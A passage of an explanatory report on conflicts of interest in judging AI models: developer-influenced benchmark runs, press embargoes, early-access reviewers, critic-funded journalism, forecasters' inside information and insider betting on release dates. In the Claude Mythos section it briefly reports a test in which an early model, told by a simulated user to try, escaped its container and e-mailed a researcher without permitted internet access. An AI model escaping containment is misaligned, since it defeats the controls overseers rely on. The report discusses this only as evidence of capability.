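| o3, April 2025 | Low | 41% |
| o3, April 2025 | Medium | 53% |
| o3, April 2025 | High | No reliable score |

OpenAI confirmed that the preview and released models were different. The released model could also read images, had extra training for chat and other products, and had less computing power for each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released model on them directly. It's impossible to tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. "Low" also means different things in the two tests.

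ARC Prize disclosed much of this in December. It reported that it had tested two levels of compute "at OpenAI's direction", that the model had been trained on ARC puzzles, and that it had not tested a version without that training to see how much it helped. The cost was harder to establish because the preview was never sold. ARC Prize now estimates $4,560 per task for the high setting, while *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the benchmark's next version, put it at $20,000.

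The December result gave forecasters sound evidence that OpenAI could build a system that solved these puzzles, but a customer choosing a model in April needed the second set of results. Customers will misread the headline "o3 scores 88%", so any report of the score should name the model as o3-preview and give the compute setting.

ARC Prize was also careful in reporting results for the released version of o3. At the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given it about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure as a score, because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first.

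### Testing before release in 2026

Arena still lets developers test several versions in secret. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers receive the results privately and may withdraw an unreleased model while voting is under way, but nobody can stop a public model's test once it begins. Arena marks a score that includes pre-release votes as "preliminary" until it has enough new ones. A developer that wants a score listed before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if that turns out to be false. These rules guard against a developer switching models and, once enough new votes arrive, against a lucky score. But Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' main proposals, which were to publish every score and limit private versions to a fixed number, such as three at a time.

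ARC Prize has taken money from AI laboratories since November 2025, when it announced five as sponsors. Its testing policy says that ARC Prize names all its donors and that none can edit or delay a result. ARC Prize publishes results for unreleased models within 30 days of release, and staff with a personal interest in a laboratory take no part in decisions about it. Three academics review the policy, but not individual results. The policy also caps the cost of a run on the semi-private tasks at $10,000, but every run that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra cost over $17,000.

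ARC Prize tests a model only after the developer agrees not to keep the puzzles. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic insisted on storing all prompts to the model for 30 days. ARC Prize's refusal to test one of the year's most important models is better evidence of its independence than anything in its policy.

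ARC Prize also found a good way to handle a developer's advice. In July 2026 OpenAI complained publicly that the ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages when the history grew too long. Changing two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI clearly stood to benefit from the change, but its complaint was reasonable because its own products use those settings.

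ARC Prize kept its standard harness and added a second one with the developer's settings. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The finding that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels also came from the second harness. Although the scores were labelled, The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

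Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on many benchmarks, also accepts early access. It tested Claude Fable 5 before launch and found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered about 8% of the tasks because Anthropic's safety filters had diverted them. It counted those answers, so its score measured the service customers would get rather than Fable 5 alone. Another tester, Vals AI, published scores with and without the older model's answers. On one set of science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% with them and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

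A developer that gives a tester early access knows which account the tester is using and could give it better service. Artificial Analysis therefore has a "mystery shopper policy", its co-founder George Cameron told the podcast Latent Space. It registers accounts that developers can't identify, runs its tests through them, and tells developers that it does this. The policy can't be used before launch, when every account needs the developer's approval, but it gives developers a reason not to favour a known tester.

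### When to trust a launch-day score

The benchmark maker should run the test itself, on problems whose answers the developer has never had, and should commit beforehand to publishing the result, whatever it is. OpenAI's launch page for Astra shows why it matters who runs the test. The page first listed a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, with a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, which OpenAI later changed to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the version, the harness and the run (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

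The published result should also include the version, setting and harness used, and confirmation that customers can get the same configuration. Any models used for comparison should have been tested under the same conditions. Readers also need to know how many versions and settings the developer tried, but none of these organisations requires developers to publish that number.

Few launch-day scores meet all these conditions, but some failures matter less than others. If a model's true success rate on a set of 300 problems is 2%, reporting only the best score from 27 equally good versions would raise it to about 4%. Such selection can't explain o3's 25% on FrontierMath, although access to the answers could. On the Arena, two copies of one model finished 17 points apart, so a ten-point lead on launch day is very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

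## How do embargoes and early access affect reporting on new models?

Most people never read a system card or a benchmark's testing policy, and instead hear about a new model from a news story, a newsletter or a video. Its author may have had information from the developer for days under an embargo. In other fields, some sources have also told reporters whom they may consult before the embargo ends. This is much worse than an embargo alone, because a reporter who can't call an outside expert has little chance of finding out what is wrong with a claim before repeating it.

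### What each side gets

Science reporters willingly adopted embargoes in the 1920s. An embargo lets a reporter check a story without worrying that someone else will publish first. Ruth Francis, head of press relations at the journal *Nature*, makes the usual defence in Physics World's *Mind the hack* that embargoes give the media time to gather information, speak to the researchers and get complicated work right. In return, the source gets a burst of coverage at a time it chose.

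How much time reporters need is disputed. Peter Wrobel, also of *Nature*, conceded in an American Physical Society article that most stories don't take even three days to write. In the same article, Alexandra Witze, a former newspaper science reporter, called the argument that embargoes improve accuracy "insulting" to journalists, who cover politics and disasters without such help.

Embargoes also differ in how many people receive the information. Scholarly journals send advance copies to hundreds and sometimes thousands of journalists, according to the publisher's summary of Kiernan's *Embargoed Science*. An embargo that broad mostly stops reporters from racing one another. A briefing for a dozen people gives them an advantage over everyone else and a reason to keep the source happy. No general rule prevents such briefings. Even Regulation Fair Disclosure, which restricts what US-listed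 companies may tell favoured investors, does not cover what they tell the press.

Journalists have no legal duty to respect an ordinary embargo. They seldom break one, mainly because of peer pressure, according to research published by the European Journalism Observatory. But a writer who signs an NDA to try an unreleased model could be sued for breaking it, as well as lose the next invitation.

### The FDA's ban on outside comment

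The best-documented abuse of embargoes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016 the journalist Charles Seife described the agency's "close-hold" embargoes in Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*. Selected reporters got the news a day or so early if they promised that, until the embargo ended, they would seek comment only from people the FDA had approved. Seife was suing the agency for documents at the time, so he was not neutral, but much of his evidence consists of the FDA's own e-mails and plans.

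The FDA first openly barred reporters from seeking outside comment on embargoed news in January 2011. When a reporter asked whether the ban was real, an official replied, "YOU CANNOT call around and get comment". Health journalists protested, and in June the agency adopted a policy that let reporters show embargoed material to outsiders who agreed to keep it secret. Despite this policy, the agency continued to hold "close-hold" briefings, which bar reporters from seeking outside comment before the embargo lifts.

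In February 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration invited ten reporters from leading news organisations to hear about a new public health advertising campaign. A planning document said coverage was guaranteed, but the briefing would give the agency "an opportunity to shape the news stories". All the outlets except the *New York Times* ran stories the next day. Only NPR, which published hours after the others, and CNN, in a midday update, managed to include a reaction from outside the agency. None of the stories discussed whether the campaign would work, although many such campaigns have failed.

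Two months later the FDA used the same terms for its proposed rules on electronic cigarettes, which were far more controversial. The tobacco industry generally disliked the added regulation, while anti-smoking groups tended to think the rules were weak and late. The Associated Press's first story quoted only the heads of the FDA and its tobacco centre. The reporter added outside comments later that day, after the first version had been published.

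When the FDA suspected that a reporter had approached a member of Congress, an official warned the whole group that anyone who broke the embargo would lose access to future briefings. Only the *New York Times* told its readers about the ban, in a single sentence, and its reporter apologised after an FDA official complained. In a follow-up for *Scientific American*, "In Washington Speak, Censorship Is Called 'Transparency'", Seife reported that the agency's press leadership had wanted the terms "communicated verbally", which would leave no record. The FDA acknowledged the practice in January 2017 and said it would no longer allow it.

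A source can also do harm by offering reporters a list of experts. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics gave about a dozen reporters advance news of a claimed detection of gravitational waves from the early universe, but let them talk only to scientists who had already seen the papers. The approved list included theorists but no experimentalists, who were the only people likely to spot the flaw. The signal turned out to be cosmic dust. The centre presumably believed its own result and was not trying to hide anything.

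Reporters covering AI could easily end up in a similar position without any formal ban. Before a launch, the only outsiders who have used the model are those the developer selected, and many are under NDA. Reporters may be free to call any expert, but one who hasn't used the model can comment only on the developer's description of it. The most useful part of an early briefing may therefore be the system card, which an independent expert can criticise without access to the model. If reporters get only a draft announcement, the extra days help them describe the company's claims more fluently but do little to help them find problems.

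### What researchers have measured

Lemke, Brede and colleagues (2022), in *Research articles promoted in embargo e-mails receive higher citations and altmetrics*, measured how closely coverage follows a publisher's choice of what to promote. They identified 715 scientific papers from 2016 and 2017 that publishers had highlighted in embargoed e-mails to journalists, and paired each with a randomly chosen paper from the same journal and month that the e-mails had not mentioned.

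| | Promoted papers | Comparison papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average mentions in mainstream media | 26.1 | 2.5 |
| Median mentions in mainstream media | 9 | 0 |
| Papers with no mainstream mention | 8% | 75% |

These differences are very large, but they don't show how much of the attention the e-mails caused, because publishers presumably promote papers that journalists would have found interesting anyway. Lemke and colleagues leave the question open, but they describe an earlier study that came closer to answering it by comparing medical papers the *New York Times* had covered with similar ones it had not. The covered papers received more citations from other scientists, except when the *Times* had written about them during a strike and the newspaper never reached readers. That suggests publicity itself has some effect, at least on citations.

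The wording of a press release matters too. Sumner and colleagues, cited by Lemke and colleagues, found that exaggerated news stories about health research were strongly associated with exaggerated press releases. Caveats in the news also often came from press releases, and including them did not seem to reduce coverage. If the same is true of AI, OpenAI could have put its warning about GPT-6 Astra's perfect hacking score in the launch announcement, where more reporters would have seen it, without losing much coverage.

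The strongest evidence on access comes from financial journalism. *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks* (Xu, 2024) examined merger stories in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Financial Times* from 1997 to 2016. Xu assumed that a reporter had a working relationship with the buying company if they had written several exclusive stories about it in the previous twelve months. Stories by these reporters contained about 37% fewer negative words. Stories by reporters who had attended the same college as the company's chief executive contained 20% fewer, and stories by those with a social media connection contained 59% fewer.

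When well-connected reporters covered a company's deal, its shares rose more on the day of publication, but the gains reversed in the long run. This suggests that the stories were too favourable, rather than that the reporters knew their contacts' deals were better. Connected reporters also used less accurate language and were more likely to leave journalism later for the industry they had covered. The study is observational, so it can't rule out every other explanation, but the pattern is roughly what one would expect if reporters gave kinder coverage in exchange for access.

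A company that cuts off a critical journalist can make other reporters fear losing access too, which deters them from writing critically. *Avoiding Bad Press* describes this effect, as well as how chief executives try to win journalists' favor after poor earnings.

There appears to be no study of how AI developers' briefings affect coverage, though one would be quite easy to do. Researchers could compare first-day stories about a model by reporters who attended the briefing with stories by those who did not, counting the outside experts quoted and the system card warnings reported. The comparison would be imperfect because developers choose whom to brief, but it would be better than the present evidence, which consists of individual cases.

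### Writers who tried the models early

Some of the most informative cases come from independent writers, who tend to disclose more than newspapers do. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI invited the programmer Simon Willison (2025) and four other developers to its headquarters. Willison had to sign an NDA and a waiver that let OpenAI use video of him. The five were paid to spend a couple of hours trying the model while a professional camera crew filmed them for a promotional video.

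Willison also had about two weeks of preview access to GPT-5. On launch day he called it "my new favorite model" and said it rarely made serious mistakes. There is no reason to doubt that he meant it. He publishes his sources of income, says he accepts no sponsored content, and calls his credibility one of his most valuable assets. His disclosures are unusually specific. Microsoft covered his flight, hotel and some dinners for a preview of a GitHub product. Nvidia sent him a computer with an embargo date but did not ask for any say over his review, and he wrote that he would have refused such a request.

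Theo Browne, another of the five, fared worse. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, Browne loved the early GPT-5, but many ordinary users hated the released one, and some of them called him a shill. Browne replied that the released model was not the one he had tested. If so, he had the same problem as anyone who relied on o3-preview's scores, because his report was honest but described a model that customers never got. Disclosing early access doesn't solve this. A writer also has to try the public version, preferably before the first review has influenced readers.

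The academic Ethan Mollick had early access to GPT-5.5 and wrote about it in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* (2026). At the end of the post, he says that he takes no money from AI laboratories and that OpenAI did not see the post in advance. He also apologises for any errors because he didn't know all the details of the launch. Reviewers with early access may therefore still lack facts they would want. The post is enthusiastic, but Mollick criticises the model's long fiction for overwrought sentences and characters who all talk the same way.

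Two writers, one with early access to Claude Fable 5 and one without, both praised the model. Mollick, who had it before its release in June 2026, described it as "a very real leap" in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. Willison (2026), who had no early access, called it "something of a beast" after about five and a half hours with the public version. Both also noted that it was expensive. Early access therefore doesn't seem to explain Mollick's verdict, but this is a rough comparison of only two writers, and Willison had received previews of other models, including GPT-5.5.

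The extra time improved what Mollick could report. One of his projects kept Fable working for nine and a half hours, longer than Willison's whole first session. Wrobel may be right that nobody needs five days to write up a journal article, but reviewing a model that can work for hours on one project takes longer than reading a paper. The case for early access is therefore stronger in AI than in most science reporting, provided that the developer doesn't choose only sympathetic reviewers. Readers can't check that, because they never see who wasn't invited.

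### Claude Mythos, the model few people could test

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public, mainly because of what it could do to software security. Anyone to whom Anthropic had not given access had to judge this claim from the company's documents and the accounts of people with access.

Several outside accounts repeated one anecdote from those documents. Williams (2026), in *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, opens with Sam Bowman, an Anthropic safety researcher, eating a sandwich in a park when he gets an e-mail from a model that was not supposed to have internet access. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, which retells Anthropic's findings for a general audience, includes the same anecdote and also explains that a simulated user had instructed an early version of the model to try to escape.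 Given that instruction, the story is good evidence that the model could get out of that container but little evidence about whether it would try to without being asked. All the retellings describe one test by one company, though a reader who met the anecdote in several places might mistake them for additional evidence.

An outsider judging the broader claim about hacking would want to know how many of the flaws the model reported were false alarms, and how existing security tools performed on the same software. A reporter can ask for these figures without using the model, but a vivid story about a sandwich makes it easier to forget to ask.

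Critics thought the press had done Anthropic's marketing for it. Jim Naureckas, editor of FAIR.org, which criticises the American media, gives the sales pitch in the subtitle of *The AI Mythos* (2026): if we can destroy the world, "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund". In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus recalled that an Axios post had helped start the panic, that the *New York Times* columnist Tom Friedman had joined in, and that Anthropic's valuation had then jumped. Two months later, Marcus noted, the world had not ended and Anthropic was selling the model, with some added guardrails, to anyone who could pay.

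Marcus is right that alarming claims can be good for business, and that the press had limited means of checking this one. But the public release is weak evidence that the warning was false. Mollick reported that Fable's guardrails essentially prevented any use for cybersecurity, so the June release did not offer customers the abilities Anthropic had withheld in April. Early reviewers could test Fable on games, maps and academic papers, but not on the cybersecurity skills that had made Mythos famous.

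Later tests make the claim about capability look fairly sound. By June, METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to find the limits of Claude Mythos 5. Hacking ability was also spreading beyond Anthropic's models. Gwern's *'GPT-5.5' directory* lists a UK AI Security Institute report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the Institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. OpenAI had begun offering GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April, the same month that Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous to release. The April coverage was probably right to treat AI hacking as serious news, but a reader who concluded that the danger was confined to one company's unreleased model would have been misled.

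### Money from the industry's critics

People other than AI developers would also like to influence reporting on AI. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025, Semafor) reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The reporter was a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career journalists to work in newsrooms for several months. Its funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risks and appeared in the NBC story. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

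Tarbell has also supported reporting at Bloomberg, *Time*, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times*. Another funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Tani describes as having ties to Anthropic. Those ties complicate the division between critics and industry, because a story that hurts OpenAI may help Anthropic, its main rival.

Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, said the centre keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows report to editors at those outlets. OpenAI declined to comment.

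The replies deal well with who controls the text. A Tarbell fellow has more freedom there than an evaluator whose report needs OpenAI's approval. But a funder can influence coverage without editing the text, by paying for more of the kind of reporting it wants. Tarbell's stated mission includes holding AI companies to account. That is a respectable aim for journalism, but a newsroom that can afford only one AI reporter may end up with one whose post exists because of that mission. Tani notes that fellows have produced stories that were positive about AI and others that criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view. Semafor had taken a fellow itself, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

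NBC should have told its readers about the connection from the start, because the funder was part of the story. By the same rule, a reporter who attended a developer's embargoed briefing should say so, and a sentence giving the terms would usually be enough.

Critical coverage alone does not show that the funders are influencing it. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American news about AI puts unusual emphasis on caution, but that much of the difference from other regions disappears after allowing for how negative North American news is in general. Comparing Tarbell fellows' stories with those of other reporters at the same publication would be a fairer test of Tarbell's influence.

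## Do forecasters with inside information predict AI progress better?

Forecasters with inside information almost certainly do better on questions where the answer depends almost entirely on a developer's own plans, such as the date of its next release. On bigger questions, such as when AI will be able to do AI research without people, nobody seems to have run a study that could show whether they have an advantage. Readers may wait years to learn whether a forecast was accurate. Until then, many judge it by the forecaster's reputation, which a past job at OpenAI or friends at Anthropic usually improves.

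### How secrets reach forecasters

Daniel Kokotajlo is the best-known forecaster who has worked for an AI developer. His August 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year later, and while he worked there he could not speculate freely in public, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The sequel he had promised appeared only after he left in 2024. Because he made his most admired forecast before he worked for a developer, it is evidence that he forecasts well, and perhaps that developers hire good forecasters, but not that inside information helps.

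Other private information comes from conversations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the automation of programming partly from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, based on a survey of Anthropic's staff and a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research.

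Previews are less useful to forecasters than to reviewers. Trying a model two weeks early hardly helps with a forecast about 2028, though it would help a lot with a bet on next week's release.

Evaluation work under an NDA gives forecasters the most detailed information but also restricts its use the most. Under METR's rule on non-public information, an employee who also forecasts in public must either leave out the best evidence or avoid seeing it. Ajeya Cotra did the latter. She discusses METR's November study of Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) and states at the top that she had not worked on the study or seen the unredacted version.

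### A change of mind without a reason

Forecasters normally persuade people by giving reasons. A forecaster who has signed an NDA may be able to give only a new number, so readers have to guess whether it reflects new evidence or trust in someone else.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that AI will automate AI research next year, and a forecaster the reader trusts moves from 20% to 50% because of evidence the forecaster can't disclose. The forecaster's odds went from 1:4 to 1:1, so the evidence multiplied them by four. Applying the same factor takes the reader's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Two more forecasters then make the same move. If each of them had found separate evidence, the three factors would multiply to 64 and the reader should be at 88%, but if they were only following the first forecaster, the reader should stay at 31%. The three announcements could be identical in both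 cases, so the reader might not be able to tell from them which estimate is right.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Kokotajlo's team, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and many sceptics among those who reconsidered their forecasts in November 2026 in response to METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Someone who heard about these revisions one at a time might take them for several pieces of evidence, though all were responses to one partly secret report.

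The forecasters also read one another's drafts, so their errors are likely to be correlated, like those of evaluators who share a setup guide. Cotra, for example, thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland for help or comments.

Kokotajlo's August forecast is unusual because readers can calculate how much deference to others changed it. In the simple version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches 20, the milestone at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Going from an uplift of 2 to 20 takes just over four doublings. The surveys of Anthropic's staff, corrected for an exceptionally strong model, suggested one doubling every 3.5 months, which would put the milestone in about November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, whose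 "subjective sense" was that progress was slower, and this moved the milestone to about May 2028.

Other people's impressions account for roughly six months of Kokotajlo's forecast. These impressions may have improved the forecast, because the surveys were poor evidence. The first survey gave a median for people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second gave a geometric mean, as the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo's organisation) acknowledges in a footnote. Few forecasters disclose enough for anyone to calculate how much other people's impressions changed their forecasts.

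### *AI 2027* and its record

Kokotajlo's sequel was *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence. Kokotajlo is the only one of the five authors whose published biography mentions a job at an AI developer. Lifland tops a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had worked in AI safety and policy, Romeo Dean was a student, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

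*AI 2027* says it drew on trends, war games, expert feedback, earlier forecasts and "experience at OpenAI". Its authors had run about 25 tabletop exercises and received comments from more than 100 people. The introduction doesn't say which predictions relied on Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI, so nobody can score those separately. The dates came largely from him. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers missed the difference, and the authors added a note about it in November 2025.

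In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. The grades in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) include these:

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
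| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team concluded that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. The benchmark forecast was worse than it looks in the table, because scores started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

The authors graded their own work, which can encourage leniency, but they published the scores and named their mistakes, including an incorrectly drawn graph of time horizons. Outsiders could also criticise the forecasting model because it was public. In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project says that some of the pseudonymous critic's points helped it develop the replacement model. Critics could not help improve a forecast in this way if it relied on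 a confidential briefing.

The team then moved its predicted dates later during 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for automating programming earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the team judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. It also recorded a clear miss in the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

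METR's study produced the largest revision. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slowed development, they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Lifland had been glad that his 2025 forecast put the superhuman coder, a less advanced milestone, in 2030 rather than 2028, the date given by the model at the time.

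The figure of 1.7 comes from dividing 2, METR's central estimate of Anthropic's overall speed-up, by 1.2, the speed-up Anthropic would have managed without AI. With 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives only about 1.2. The most urgent forecast of the year therefore depends heavily on the central estimate from a wide range.

The episode is still the best sign that detailed inside information is valuable. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had put the probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These people knew plenty of insiders, but if METR is right, they were still badly wrong about the present, partly because the public models alone could suggest a single jump, while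 Anthropic's unreleased ones showed a sustained acceleration.

Mowshowitz finds their surprise odd because employees had been saying for months that progress was speeding up. But employees have an interest in their company looking impressive, so it was reasonable to discount their claims. METR had no such interest and had seen the data, though Anthropic had supplied it.

### Forecasts that can be scored

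The closest thing to a fair comparison is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts in AI and other fields, and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

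The experts predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters, though both groups underestimated it. Across four questions about AI's performance on tests, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. For example, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Four questions on closely related subjects are a small sample. Expertise also isn't the same as inside information, since an academic can know a great deal about machine learning without having seen an unreleased model.

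A newer panel supports the same conclusion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later. The experts were right to think such a result more likely than not, but they probably didn't expect it within a year. Most of the panel's forecasts were far below those of the heads of AI companies, who now look closer to the truth on this question.

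Company heads have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress and will look prescient whenever it comes, so it would be a mistake to generalise from their successes. A better test will soon be available, because Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define the prediction precisely enough to check, and gave it about a 6% chance. The outcome of one prediction will still be weak evidence about insiders in general.

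*AI 2027* can also be compared roughly with a public survey of forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI analysed in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this benchmark. Survey respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast for the leading company was only about 10% too low. However, the questions and deadlines differed, and Kokotajlo's team could have done better on revenue through skill alone.

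Forecasters who work on the same project can still disagree widely. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as Kokotajlo's team expected. No one will be able to score the two forecasts for some time.

Working at an evaluator doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative. In November METR reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The change of tasks makes the comparison imprecise, but her original forecast now looks quite good, and her criticism of it looks premature.

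None of this isolates the effect of inside information. A proper study would ask developer staff, evaluators under NDA, well-connected outsiders and general forecasters the same questions on the same day. It would record what private information each person had, and adjust for skill using their past accuracy on subjects other than AI. Better still, it would ask evaluators for forecasts just before and just after they gained access to a developer. Some questions should be about internal matters, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, and the developer would agree to publish the answers a year later.

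The study would need many questions to detect a small difference in accuracy. Forecasting researchers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives 4% to an event that occurs scores 0.92, and someone who gives 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the difference between two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. By the usual statistical standards, a study with 38 questions could then reliably detect only an average gap of about 0.07 or more. Detecting a gap of 0.03 would take about 200 questions, and more if many of them depend on the same few models. The groups' similar accuracy in the 2022 tournament therefore doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either one.

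### Betting on release dates

On Polymarket and Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Release dates are a popular thing to bet on, and AI developers' employees often know them in advance. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total, according to Drew, in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*.

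In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not identify the employee or the trades. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes the story, adds that the data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts since March 2023, around events such as the releases of Sora and GPT-5. The firm looked at account age, trading history and bet size. Those are reasonable clues, but a new account that made one large, lucky bet would look much the same.

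The exchanges have been inconsistent about insider trading. Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets add a "signal" to the noise, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Yet in the month OpenAI's firing became public, Kalshi announced that it had suspended an editor of MrBeast's YouTube videos for two years and fined him $20,000 over about $4,000 of trades. Kalshi also alerted federal regulators, and the editor's employer later fired him, Fortune (2026) reported. By June the exchanges were hurrying to curb insider trading under pressure from Congress, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026).

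The argument that insider trading makes prediction markets more accurate has some force. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if a launch happens on Thursday costs 30 cents. An employee who knows the launch will go ahead earns 70 cents on each contract, and the buying pushes the price towards a dollar, which gives everyone watching a better forecast. But the employee earns more by buying slowly and keeping the price low, so the public learns less than this argument suggests. The profit also comes from other traders, who will stop trading if they expect to lose to OpenAI's staff. The market will then become less accurate on questions that no employee can answer. An employee with influence over the schedule might also delay a launch to win a bet.

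The public gains very little from learning a release date two days early. It would gain much more from an accurate market price on whether evaluators will find a dangerous ability in the next model, but the evaluators are best placed to correct that price, and they would break their NDAs by betting. OpenAI's stated policy covers its own employees. Evaluators, benchmark makers and journalists who hear about a release in advance could place the same bets. Their agreements should explicitly forbid this, since honest assessors would lose nothing from a ban.

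## What did the 2003 Global Settlement change, and did it work?

In the Global Settlement of April 2003, ten of the largest American investment firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their stock analysts from their bankers. Regulators had accused the firms of letting bankers push analysts to recommend companies whose business the bankers wanted. After the settlement, analysts' ratings became less optimistic, and the analysts with the strongest conflicts of interest seem to have changed most. It is much less clear whether analysts' advice became more useful, or how much of the change came from the settlement rather than from other rules of the same period.

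### How bankers influenced ratings

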